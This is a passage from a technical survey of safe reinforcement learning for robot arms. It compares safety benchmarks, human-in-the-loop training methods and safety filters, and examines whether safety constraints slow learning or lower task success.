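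How much a violation should count against a success depends on how much harm the violation does and how much the finished task is worth. Across all of ManiGuard's standard tasks, the fine-tuned π0.5 completes 31.8% of trials and violates a rule in 17.5%. If the harm from one violation is more than about 1.8 times the value of a finished task, the owner is better off leaving the robot switched off, even though doing nothing scores zero on safe success.

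A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how serious the harm was. In the GR00T tests, an arm that pushes with 75 newtons for one step loses one point of health, and the trial counts as unsafe, just as it would if the arm shattered a wineglass. In the reinforcement learning tests, where the threshold is 95 points, the same push would count as safe. Safe success rates from the two sets of tests are therefore not comparable, even though they come from the same benchmark. Reporting average health next to the rate, as Balaji and colleagues do for GR00T, largely solves this. SafeManip's count of violations and their duration also helps, but a long violation isn't always serious.

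The hardest problem is that a benchmark counts only the harms its designers thought of. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a module trained by reinforcement learning that steers a vision-language-action model around obstacles, and judges it by task success without collisions. It leaves harm from contact or force for future work, so an arm that crushed the object in its grip could still score a safe success. ManiGuard's Cabinet rule forbids toppling or dropping the objects but also sets no limit on force, so the arm may slam the drawer as long as everything stays upright. OopsieVerse would register the slam if the force were high enough, but it would not flag carrying an open jar. Researchers could run both kinds of check on the same trials, since each uses only the simulator's state.

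## Measuring learning on the physical robot

The main argument for comparing methods on a physical robot is that damage can occur even when no one has written a rule against it, such as when too much force bends a connector pin. A real arm also has camera delay, gripper pads that wear smooth and cables that snag. Someone has to watch the robot and often put the parts back after each attempt.

Learning on hardware used to take too long for the argument to have much practical use, but that is no longer true for short tasks at a single workstation. *ReF-HIL* reached 90% success on each of its five tasks, including picking up a plug and inserting it into a power strip, after 18 to 63 minutes of training on a real arm. Researchers who hold this view compare methods by how much robot time and human help each one needs before the arm can do the task alone.

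### Training with a person at the controls

Most recent studies of this kind build on HIL-SERL, the 2024 system by Luo and colleagues, or compare themselves with it. Training follows these steps:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from them to give the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The demonstrations go into a first data store.
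3. The arm attempts the task on its own, and every step goes into a second store.
4. If the arm gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over briefly and then hands back control. These corrections go into both stores.
5. Meanwhile, a separate program updates the policy, drawing half of each batch of data from each store, and regularly sends the new version to the arm.
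6. A scripted motion or the operator resets the scene for the next attempt. The operator steps in often at first and less as the policy improves.

The updates are off-policy, which means that the policy can learn from actions it didn't choose, including the operator's. A critic network estimates the reward that each action will lead to:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

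Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the reward r is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.97, an action 20 steps before completion has a value of about 0.54, and one 100 steps before it about 0.05. Until the arm first completes the task, every recorded reward is 0, which gives no basis for preferring one action over another. Demonstrations and corrections help because they contain successes, and the equal split gives them more weight in training. If the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second 48,000, the program uses each step in the first store 16 times as often as each step in the second.

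If the arm swings towards the glass and the operator steers it clear and then finishes the task, the critic may assign a high value to the swing because it led to a success. Luo and colleagues advise operators to avoid long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates and can make training unstable, whereas short, specific corrections worked better.

### Who keeps the robot safe

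HIL-SERL's learning algorithm has no cost function, cost budget or safety critic. The policy may learn to avoid dangerous states because the operator's corrections lead away from them, but its objective does not require it to. The controller and the operator provide most of the protection during training.

For contact tasks, Luo and colleagues use an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a spring stretched between the gripper and the commanded point. The controller also keeps that point within a set distance Δ of the gripper, which limits the spring force:

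$$F_{\text{spring}} = K \cdot \min\big(\lVert x_{\text{command}} - x \rVert,\ \Delta\big)$$

With a stiffness K of 1,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of 1 cm, the spring pushes with at most 10 newtons. Without the limit, a command to move 10 cm beyond a jammed box would produce 100 newtons. The formula doesn't cover the momentum of a fast-moving arm. It also doesn't apply to HIL-SERL's dynamic tasks, such as flipping an object in a pan, where the policy commands forces directly.

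Engineers can also restrict where the arm moves. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) kept the gripper inside a 15 by 24 by 10 cm space while the robot learned to open a cabinet.

The operator can prevent harms that no fixed limit covers, but only if those harms develop slowly. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched videos of 100 robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks varied by over a third of a second. For one, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 10 cm per second to travel 33 cm.

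The controller still limits the robot's force after training ends and the operator leaves. If the finished policy breaks nothing, the force limit may be the reason, so a comparison of algorithms is fair only if they all use the same controller and workspace.

### Robot time and human help

The most common measure of speed is the number of minutes until the arm reaches a target success rate, usually 90%, without help. This time depends on how many episodes the rate covers. Zhao and colleagues average over ten episodes and *ReF-HIL* over 20. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has a 15% chance of at least nine successes in any ten episodes, but only a 4% chance of at least 18 in 20, so it is easier to reach 90% early by luck with the shorter window. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring success after a fixed amount of robot time, in a separate test at the end.

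Studies average the human intervention rate, the share of robot steps under human control, in different ways. If the arm finishes one episode alone in 20 steps and the operator controls 100 of the 200 steps in the next, the rate over all steps is 100/220, or 45%, but the average of the two episodes' rates (0% and 50%) is 25%.

A low rate doesn't always mean little work for the operator. In an hour of training, the operator steers for about 20 minutes at a rate of 34% and about nine minutes at 15%. But an operator who has to catch dangerous moments must watch for the full hour in both cases.

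The record should also include resets and hardware stops, which occur when the controller or an emergency button halts the arm. If each of 300 resets takes a person 15 seconds, resetting adds 75 minutes. Published training times may leave this time out. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) reports 18,000 steps in 29 minutes for its shortest run and 82,000 in 131 minutes for its longest. Both runs average just over ten steps per second, which suggests that the clock ran only while the arm was moving.

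### From HIL-SERL to automatic help

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on ten assembly and handover tasks, while imitation learning from the same amount of human data reached between 2% and 95%. Most tasks needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours. In ten attempts at assembling a whole shelf, HIL-SERL succeeded every time and imitation learning succeeded once.

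Later methods try to get more out of each correction or to need fewer of them. SiLRI, the method by Zhao and colleagues, allows for operators who make mistakes. It estimates the operator's average action β(s) in each state and how much those actions vary, σ(s), and requires

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

where π(s) is the policy's action and κ a constant. The policy has to stay close to the operator where the operator is consistent, and can look for something better where the operator hesitates. A separate Lagrange multiplier for each state enforces this. The mathematics resembles that of a cost budget, but the constraint limits how far the robot departs from the operator and says nothing about harm.

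Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight physical tasks and report that it reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the cabinet task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes and HIL-SERL about 35. After 65 minutes of training to hang a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test trials and HIL-SERL in none.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back to within 5 mm, but never to a part of the path it has already passed. If the gripper makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These interventions stop permanently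 once the arm completes an episode with fewer than ten of them.

On six tasks, AutoSERL needed 8 to 45 minutes to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests, while HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes. AutoSERL was faster on the three hanging tasks, equally fast on two and slower on USB insertion. The scene was the same in every episode of this comparison, which suits a method that follows one path.

UniIntervene, by Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, steps in when progress stalls. One network estimates V, how close the arm is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another predicts the shortfall in progress over the last eight steps:

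$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

Here ΔV is the change in V at each step. R is about 0.017 if V has been stuck at 0.4, but about −0.05 if V has risen by 0.02 per step to reach 0.4. When the predicted R is zero or more, a recovery policy takes over and steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier run.

UniIntervene++, its successor from October 2026, learns during training when to use each of three controllers: the policy itself, a correction towards a demonstrated path, and a task program that uses the objects' estimated positions. It periodically runs the policy alone to check how much the policy still relies on the other two controllers.

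The table gives averages over five physical tasks in each study. Three of the tasks appear in both.

| Method | Success, Deng and colleagues | Human-controlled steps | Success, Lin and colleagues | Human-controlled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Failure-Aware RL | 77% | 24.6% | – | – |
| AutoSERL | – | – | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
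| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Deng and colleagues describe their result as 8.6% higher success with 57% fewer human interventions. Both figures are relative changes. Success rose by seven percentage points. The 57% is the reduction in steps under human control, so it doesn't show how often the operator stepped in.

The 0.8% intervention rate for UniIntervene++ leaves out automatic help and the human work of preparing the task program. On the ring transfer task, a person controlled only 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds in 131 minutes. But averaged over the five tasks, the policy had help for 56% of its training steps, nearly all of it automatic. When Lin and colleagues tested two tasks without the task program, success fell to zero on both.

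GAINS is designed to handle operators' inconsistent timing. It learns the range of returns that each action might produce, then picks the action whose worse outcomes are least bad. On two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, averaged over three training runs.

Zhang and colleagues also count safety violations, but only in simulation. They define a violation as leaving the workspace, exceeding a speed limit or hitting the robot's own body. On a task where the arm pushes three boxes into place, the finished GAINS policy succeeded in 94% of trials without a violation, while HIL-SERL succeeded in 27%. When Zhang and colleagues removed GAINS's cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13 points and training produced 28 more violations on average. The violations don't cover contact force, so these results don't show that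 GAINS handles objects gently.

### Was the intervention for safety?

Liu and colleagues found that operators step in during HIL-SERL when the arm hovers in one place, moves away from the target because the critic is wrong, risks hitting an obstacle, or jams near the object. Hovering and moving away waste time but need not harm anything. Deng and colleagues conclude that slow, unproductive exploration accounts for most of the human effort, and catastrophic failure for less. If they are right, the intervention rate mainly measures human labour.

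The distinction can change which method looks best. UniIntervene's trigger doesn't respond to danger. An arm that pushes the box steadily towards its square while crushing the glass is making progress, so R stays negative and only the human operator can stop it. Failure-Aware RL aims to prevent failures that a person would have to repair. It has the lowest success of the three reinforcement learning methods in Deng and colleagues' comparison, but they didn't count such failures, so the ranking doesn't reflect any it prevented. GAINS mixes the two kinds of intervention in its training signal, because the penalty is 1 point both for a safety violation and for the step before any takeover.

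The intervention rate also depends on the operator's instructions. Zhao and colleagues tell operators to complete the first three to five episodes themselves. After that, the first time the arm goes badly off course, operators should let it continue until time runs out, and they should step in early only if it repeats the mistake. Waiting helps the arm explore and lowers the intervention rate. It is reasonable when the arm is closing a bin inside a fenced workspace, but not when it is working next to something fragile, such as a glass.

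The operator's skill also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' test of pushing a T-shaped block, the skilled operator needed 99 steps per episode and the unskilled one needed 125. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two operators, and its results varied less between them than an imitation method's did.

The rate can vary widely even within the same laboratory. On a whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in Deng and colleagues' study and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues'. UniIntervene's rate on that task was 10.9% in both, so the later study may have reused the figure from the earlier runs. If so, part of UniIntervene's advantage in the later study could reflect a change of operator or set-up.

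Robot time varies even more between laboratories, as HIL-SERL's results on plugging in a connector show.

| Study | Task | HIL-SERL's result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 100% after 2.5 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | Insert a USB plug already in the gripper | 50 of 50 after 6 minutes |
| Lin and colleagues | Insert a USB plug | 90% of 60 trials |
| *ReF-HIL* | Pick up a power plug and insert it | 0 of 60 trials |

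The studies differ in their tasks and in how freely the arm can move. Liu and colleagues let the gripper rotate by only about half a degree either way during USB insertion. Zhao and colleagues left rotation free, and point out that HIL-SERL depends on a narrow workspace to learn efficiently. Restricting movement therefore shortens training as well as protecting the robot, so a training time is hard to interpret without knowing how restricted the arm was.

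The small number of trials adds to the uncertainty. Deng and colleagues tested each method 20 times per task, so a five-point difference on one task is a single trial. Over all 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for UniIntervene's seven-point lead over HIL-SERL runs from about −3 to 17 points. The fall in human control is more convincing, because it was at least 14 points on every task. Lin and colleagues ran 300 trials per method, and the interval for UniIntervene++'s six-point lead is about 1 to 11 points. These intervals cover only chance variation in the tests, and another training run might produce a better or worse policy. The spread that *ReF-HIL* reports also comes from repeated tests, not repeated training.

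### What a log should record

Hardware results still show human work that simulator scores leave out. When Lin and colleagues ran AutoSERL on new tasks, the gripper sometimes missed the ring, and the arm continued along the demonstrated path without it. Somebody then had to step in, and the intervention rate measures how often this happens. Hardware also allows a direct check for damage. After HIL-SERL assembled a motherboard, Luo and colleagues switched the computer on and it started.

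What these studies leave out of their main results is the force on the objects, the damage done and the number of hardware stops. Most of this would be cheap to collect, since several of the arms already measure force as an input to the policy. An invented log for the box task could look like this:

| Time | Who stepped in | Reason | Peak force just before | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:12 | Operator | No progress | 6 N | Policy resumed after 10 seconds |
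| 09:47 | Operator | About to hit the glass | 1 N | Policy resumed after 1 second |
| 15:30 | Controller | Force limit reached | 20 N | Arm stopped, operator restarted it |
| 22:05 | Nobody | – | 8 N | Glass fell over, reset took 3 minutes |

The first entry adds ten times as much to the intervention rate as the second, and the other two add nothing, even though the glass fell over in the last one.

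*ReF-HIL* already separates brief corrections from takeovers that last until the task is complete, and it has the operator mark states from which the arm can't recover. These labels don't show why the operator stepped in. The operator could record the reason immediately with a second pedal or button. Because operators judge the same failure differently from one viewing to the next, a second person should also label the video without knowing which method was running.

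The log should also store the action the policy proposed when the operator took over, along with the arm's speed and its distance from the glass. Researchers could then check whether the arm was about to hit something or the operator was only being careful. They could report separate rates for interventions made for safety and those made to help the robot, alongside any harm that still occurred.

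## Do safety constraints slow learning or lower final performance?

Researchers have found that safety limits can either hurt or help a robot's performance. An arm that must go around a glass takes a longer path than one that may push through it, which can add time or lower task success. But an arm that pushes through may jam the box against the glass and never reach the square, in which case the limit would have helped. Which effect is larger depends on the task, the method and the policy the robot starts with.

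### Why limits could hurt or help

A safety constraint leaves the reward unchanged but rules out some policies, so the best permitted policy can at most match the best policy overall. If a robot arm can earn a reward of at most 10 by scraping past a glass and 9 by going around it, banning contact lowers the best achievable reward by 1, however well the arm learns.

Safety constraints can also make a good policy harder to find. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Safety Correction from Baseline* that a robot needs many trials to master a difficult skill, but a safe learning algorithm often confines it to behaviour already known to be safe.

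*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause of delay. At each update, the algorithm estimates which change to the policy would raise reward fastest and which would lower safety cost fastest. If these directions are more than 90 degrees apart, a small step in the reward direction also raises cost. The robot then exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm corrects the policy, and much of the data collected in between is wasted.

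The ESPO method takes the direction of policy change that raises reward and the one that lowers cost, and removes from each the part that works against the other goal. For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward direction is (1, 0), and the cost-lowering direction is (−0.5, 1), so the two are 117 degrees apart. The corrected reward direction is (0.8, 0.4), which leaves the cost unchanged and raises reward 80% as fast. ESPO also collects more data when the directions conflict and less when they agree. On two simulated benchmarks, it needed 25% to 29% fewer samples than earlier methods, which suggests that reward and safety conflict during only part of training.

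Safety limits may improve performance by preventing collisions that disrupt the task. According to *VLSA*, an arm that knocks over an obstacle may hide the object it has to pick up. *SafeDojo* adds that collisions can block the arm, loosen its grip and move the target. Mathematically, a limit can't raise the best possible performance, but trained policies usually fall well short of that, so a limit that prevents collisions can make them succeed more often.

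*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests how safety affects task success in simulated navigation, where a robot follows written directions through a building. When the robot hits an obstacle, the simulator either lets it slide along the obstacle or stops it. Switching from sliding to stopping lowered success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points across six published policies. With stopping, a guard that vetoes risky forward moves, steers the robot clear and then returns control raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. With sliding, the same guard left success unchanged, although more of the successes were free of collisions. The two settings differed only in the consequence of contact, so safety improved task success only when collisions hindered the robot.

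### Early evidence of slower learning

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, varied the price of a violation directly. Their method, SMBPO, learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to rehearse ten steps ahead. In the rehearsals an unsafe state lasts for ever and gives a reward of −C at every step. With a perfect model, every unsafe action ranks below every safe one if

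$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps between the point of no return and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.11. A robot past the point of no return can still collect up to 9.6 units of discounted reward, which a penalty of this size cancels.

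The tests used four simulated robots that hop, run or walk. With larger fixed values of C, the robots had far fewer violations but gained reward more slowly, which is direct evidence of a trade-off within one method. But with C set by the formula, SMBPO earned reward similar to or higher than that of earlier model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations.

Zhang, Yan and their co-authors tested a task in which a simulated Franka arm had to push a green cube to a target while a movable red cube stood in the way. A trial succeeded only if the red cube stayed untouched. None of the earlier safe reinforcement learning methods ever completed the task when trained from scratch.

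Their own approach splits the work between two policies. A baseline policy learns the task without any safety limit, and a safe policy then stays as close to the baseline as the limit allows:

$$\min_{\pi_S}\ D(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[V_I^{\pi_S}(s)\big] \ge \Gamma$$

Here π_B is the baseline policy, π_S is the safe policy, and D is the distance between their actions. V_I is the discounted number of safe steps still to come, and Γ is its required minimum. The corrected policy reached about 80% success, compared with about 50% for the baseline policy with a filter that corrects single actions. Methods that started from a copy of the baseline and trained it under constraints stayed below 30%.

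However, the test doesn't show that constraints caused the earlier methods to fail. The arm received −1 at every step until the cube reached the target, so if the cube never got there, the arm had nothing to learn from. The baseline got around this with hindsight experience replay, which treats wherever the cube ended up as if it had been the target. The earlier safe methods trained without it, and an unconstrained method without it might have failed too.

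A second test separates learning speed from final performance more clearly. In it, a four-legged robot had to run between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. Both policies learned from scratch at the same time. After a million steps, the safe policy had a return of 898, while four earlier methods had between 330 and 571. Three of the four eventually reached higher returns, of 915 to 944, but Zhang and colleagues report that they needed 20 times as many steps to converge. In this task, training directly under the constraint greatly slowed learning but did not lower the final return.

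### Learning speed and violations in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues compared learning speed on a larger scale using CRAX, which has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It runs on graphics processors, which makes training runs of 500 million steps practical. Seven of the tasks involve robots that drive or walk. The only arm task, Reach, has no objects to handle. A two-link arm that moves in a plane must bring its tip to a target without overlapping marked hazards. In another task, a mobile robot pushes a block, but the block may pass through hazards without penalty.

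CRAX uses rewards and costs chosen so that a higher reward typically brings more cost. It can therefore measure how large the trade-off is when there is one, but not how often robots face it.

Tomilin and colleagues measure speed by reward efficiency, which is the area under the learning curve:

$$\text{RewEff}(\pi) = \frac{1}{\hat{R}^{*}\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \hat{R}^{\pi}(t)\,dt$$

Here R̂^π(t) is the average return in tests after t training steps, T₀ and T₁ are the start and end of training, and R̂* is the best final return of any constrained method on the task. Suppose R̂* is 100. A method whose return climbs steadily from 0 to 80 in the first fifth of training and then stays there scores 0.72. One whose return climbs steadily from 0 to 100 over the whole run scores 0.50, even though it finishes higher.

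Cumulative violation is the average excess over the budget d during training, as a fraction of the budget:

$$\text{CumViol}(\pi) = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}^{\pi}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

where Ĉ^π(t) is the average cost per test episode. With a budget of 25, a method whose cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards scores 0.4. So does a method whose cost is 35 from start to finish, although only the first ends up safe. The measure is therefore informative only next to the final cost.

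On the easiest level, P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the version with a PID multiplier. But it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one. On the task where a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, P3O exceeded the budget by more than the budget itself, on average. The PID version violated less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over budget.

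For these three methods, faster learning went with more violations. A fourth method, FOCOPS, which keeps each policy update small, doesn't fit this pattern. It learned fastest on the arm task and two navigation tasks, but barely learned on three of the others. The comparison leaves out unconstrained PPO, so it doesn't show how much slower the safe methods learn than one without safety constraints.

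The loss in final performance can be small. In one recorded navigation episode, unconstrained PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost is over the budget, avoided most of the hazards and still reached 31. On two of the eight tasks, even unconstrained PPO ended within the budget at the easiest level, so the limit did not exclude the behavior it had learned. In one of these tasks, a humanoid has to move forward while crouching under a low ceiling. The Lagrangian version of SAC scored 4,988 on this task and the Lagrangian version of PPO scored only 2,719, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the constraint.

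### What a tighter budget costs

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of safety constraints on reward more directly by training PPO-Lagrangian with safety budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell on every task as the budget shrank. It fell substantially more when the budget went from 25 to 15 than when it went from 35 to 25.

This asymmetry is expected when the limit applies to average cost. Suppose the best policy for a cost budget of 15 earns an average reward of 60 and the best for a budget of 35 earns 100. A robot that picks one of the two with equal probability before each episode has an average cost of at most 25 and an average reward of 80. The best policy for a budget of 25 must therefore earn at least 80, so tightening the budget from 25 to 15 loses at least 20 in reward, while loosening it to 35 gains at most 20. By the same reasoning, each further unit cut from the budget reduces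 the best achievable reward by at least as much as the one before, so the last few units before zero reduce it the most.

Some of the lost reward comes from the training method, however, and can be recovered with the right preliminary training, which differs from task to task. On the hardest version of a task where a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones, policies trained directly under the constraint were too cautious and left part of their budget unused. Policies that started from an unconstrained PPO policy used more of the budget and earned more reward. On the arm task, starting this way left every method except FOCOPS over the budget. Working up from easier versions of the arm task helped every method except the PID one.

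### Seven methods on SafeLIBERO

The best evidence for manipulation comes from SafeLIBERO, which *VLSA* introduced. It takes 16 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and adds a household object as an obstacle. On Level I the obstacle is near the target object, and on Level II it is in the arm's path. Each level has 800 episodes, 50 per task. According to *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), the official evaluator records a collision if the obstacle moves by more than 1 millimetre at any point, regardless of the force of the contact.

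*SafeDojo* compares seven methods, all starting from the same vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. For each starting scene, SafeDojo samples 16 possible action sequences and uses a learned video model to predict what each would look like. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. A sequence's cost c is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The policy then shifts towards the sequences with the highest

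$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here r is the task score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the 16 sequences, and η is a Lagrange multiplier for a cost budget of 0.2.

The table gives task success and safe success in per cent. The last column is the share of Level I successes without a collision.

| Method | Protection added | Level I: task / safe | Level II: task / safe | Safe share, Level I |
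|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (imitation only) | None | 52.12 / 39.00 | 52.12 / 43.38 | 75% |
| AEGIS | Safety filter | 32.38 / 28.50 | 33.13 / 30.50 | 88% |
| PPO | None | 54.12 / 39.88 | 52.12 / 43.25 | 74% |
| SafeVLA | Cost constraint | 54.25 / 45.00 | 56.50 / 49.50 | 83% |
| WMPO (video model) | None | 60.62 / 44.88 | 55.75 / 46.12 | 74% |
| WoVR (video model) | None | 50.62 / 37.62 | 50.12 / 44.00 | 74% |
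| SafeDojo (video model) | Cost constraint | 64.50 / 53.25 | 57.00 / 49.62 | 83% |

PPO and SafeVLA are the fairest comparison for judging the constraint, since both train by model-free reinforcement learning from the same starting policy. SafeVLA's safe success was 5 points higher than PPO's on Level I and 6 points higher on Level II, and its task success was no lower on either. Among the methods that use a video model, SafeDojo had higher safe success and task success than WMPO. On average, then, the constrained methods had no lower task success than their unconstrained counterparts.

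WMPO has no safety constraint, yet on Level I it nearly equalled SafeVLA on safe success. The gap of 0.12 points is a single episode out of 800. WMPO completed more tasks than SafeVLA, but only 74% of its completions were free of collisions, compared with 83% for SafeVLA. A method can therefore raise safe success just by completing more tasks. Comparing the two on safe success alone would miss that WMPO had about 126 unsafe successes and SafeVLA about 74.

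*SafeDojo* also tests removing the adaptive multiplier on one Level I task. Task success rose from 60% to 68%, and safe success fell from 48% to 46%. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because four more completed tasks and one fewer safe completion in 50 episodes could easily be chance. Changing the multiplier's starting value made a much larger difference on the same task.

| Starting multiplier | Task success | Safe success |
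|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Task success and safe success rise and fall together. A moderate weight on safety helped the arm finish the task, but a heavy one prevented it from finishing in many trials, which lowered safe success too. The starting value of the multiplier that sets this weight matters because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. If the predicted cost is 0.1 below the budget, the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update, so a value that starts too high stays too high for most of the run.

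### Why the same filter helped one model and hurt another

AEGIS, the barrier-function filter described earlier, did worse than the imitation baseline on both scores in *SafeDojo*'s comparison. It reduced collisions, raising the average share of collision-free trials on the Level I tasks from 64% to 82%. But on the task of putting a milk carton in a basket, collision-free trials rose from 62% to 98% while task success fell from 68% to 10%.

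*VLSA*, by AEGIS's developers, had reported the opposite. The filter raised π0.5's task success from 50.9% to 68.1% when the gripper could move but not rotate, and from 57.8% to 67.5% with full movement. *VLSA* doesn't report how often trials succeeded without a collision, but its collision figures set limits on that rate. When the gripper could not rotate, the rate was at least 46% with the filter, because 77.9% of trials were free of collisions and 68.1% succeeded. Without the filter, it was at most 18.7%, the share of trials free of collisions.

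A separate test supports the result for π0.5. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, built a similar filter that receives the obstacle's exact position once, at the start of each episode. The filter raised average task success across the four Level I task groups from 55% to 73%, and safe success from 12% to 63%.

The two starting models explain much of the difference. In Park and colleagues' Level I tests, π0.5 without a filter had a collision in 88% of trials. It completed 93% of its collision-free trials but only half of those with a collision. OpenVLA-OFT, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations, had a collision in only 36% of trials and completed 61% of its collision-free trials. These rates suggest that if a filter removed every collision and changed nothing else, success could rise by up to 38 percentage points for π0.5 and about 9 for OpenVLA-OFT.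 The true gains would probably be smaller, because the collision-free trials may also have been easier.

The filter also disrupted OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 35% of its collision-free trials with AEGIS, down from 61% without it. According to *VLSA*, this can happen when the filter lifts the arm to a height that was rare in the training data, and the policy then behaves erratically and doesn't recover. A model trained on a narrow set of safe demonstrations may be especially prone to this, although neither study tested that explanation.

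The set-ups differ too. AEGIS has to find the obstacle from camera images and depth measurements, and *SafeDojo* notes that filters of this kind need precise geometry and camera calibration. AEGIS also seems to have had a shorter time limit on the long tasks, which require placing two objects. On one of these tasks, AEGIS never succeeded and its episodes lasted exactly 500 steps, while the other methods averaged 523 to 584. The time limit can't explain its losses on the shorter tasks, though, where the limits appear to match.

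A better filter can avoid some of the disruption. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, point out that a filter that checks only the next action reacts late and then has to make a large correction, which can send the arm on a long detour or leave it stuck. π0.5 plans ten actions at a time, starting from random noise and refining the plan in ten rounds. In each round, the paper's method checks the whole predicted path and makes the smallest change that keeps every point safe, then lets the model continue refining. If the seventh action would hit a bottle, the arm starts to turn several actions earlier.

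On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method completed 81.6% of tasks and avoided collisions in 82.8% of trials, compared with 68.1% and 77.9% for AEGIS. Their method had an advantage over AEGIS because it used obstacle positions taken from the simulator. But Park and colleagues also gave their simpler filter exact positions, and it averaged only about 70% task success over the two levels, so most of the gain probably comes from planning ahead.

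### When the trade-off appears

A safety constraint raises the success rate when it prevents collisions that would have ruined the attempt, but lowers it when it rules out a working shortcut, takes up too much time, or moves the robot into situations it can't handle. In many CRAX tasks, a robot can drive through a hazard or break the speed limit and still continue, so the constraint prevents few failures and mostly lowers reward. In SafeLIBERO, obstacles get in the way of the arm and the target, so avoiding them usually helps the robot succeed.

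The trade-off is clearer on long tasks. On Level I, SafeVLA completed 38% of them and PPO completed 49%, although SafeVLA did at least as well as PPO on average across all tasks. With full movement, AEGIS lowered π0.5's success on long tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%, but raised it on all three groups of shorter tasks. A policy that must place two objects has more chances to go off course after a correction. English and colleagues' method gained most on these tasks, so some of the loss comes from how filters correct the arm.

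The trade-off can also appear when obstacles move. Park and colleagues built a second filter that tracks every object during the episode. On one group of tasks with a moving obstacle, it lowered task success from 86.5% to 66.5% but raised safe success from 14.5% to 54.5%, which is a good exchange unless collisions hardly matter.

In principle, a policy can be safe without being overly cautious. Tayal and Nambi argue that a penalty on average safety cost makes the policy trade off reward against safety even in states where there is no danger. ShieldVLA instead uses a learned critic to estimate from which states the robot can still stay safe. The policy maximizes only reward when it is well inside that region and prioritizes moving back inside when it is near the edge. ShieldVLA improves on SafeVLA in both safety cost and task success, which is consistent with this argument.

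Much less is known about learning speed in manipulation. The SafeLIBERO comparisons report results for finished policies, all of which started from a model that could already do part of the task. Learning under constraints was slowest when the robot started from scratch, as in the cube test, where it had to discover the task and the limit at the same time. It is therefore usually better to teach a robot arm the task first, in a simulator or from demonstrations, and add the constraint afterwards. The constrained policy still needs checking against its budget, since most methods exceeded it when Tomilin and colleagues tried this approach on their arm task.

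## Do comparisons in simulation predict the physical robot?

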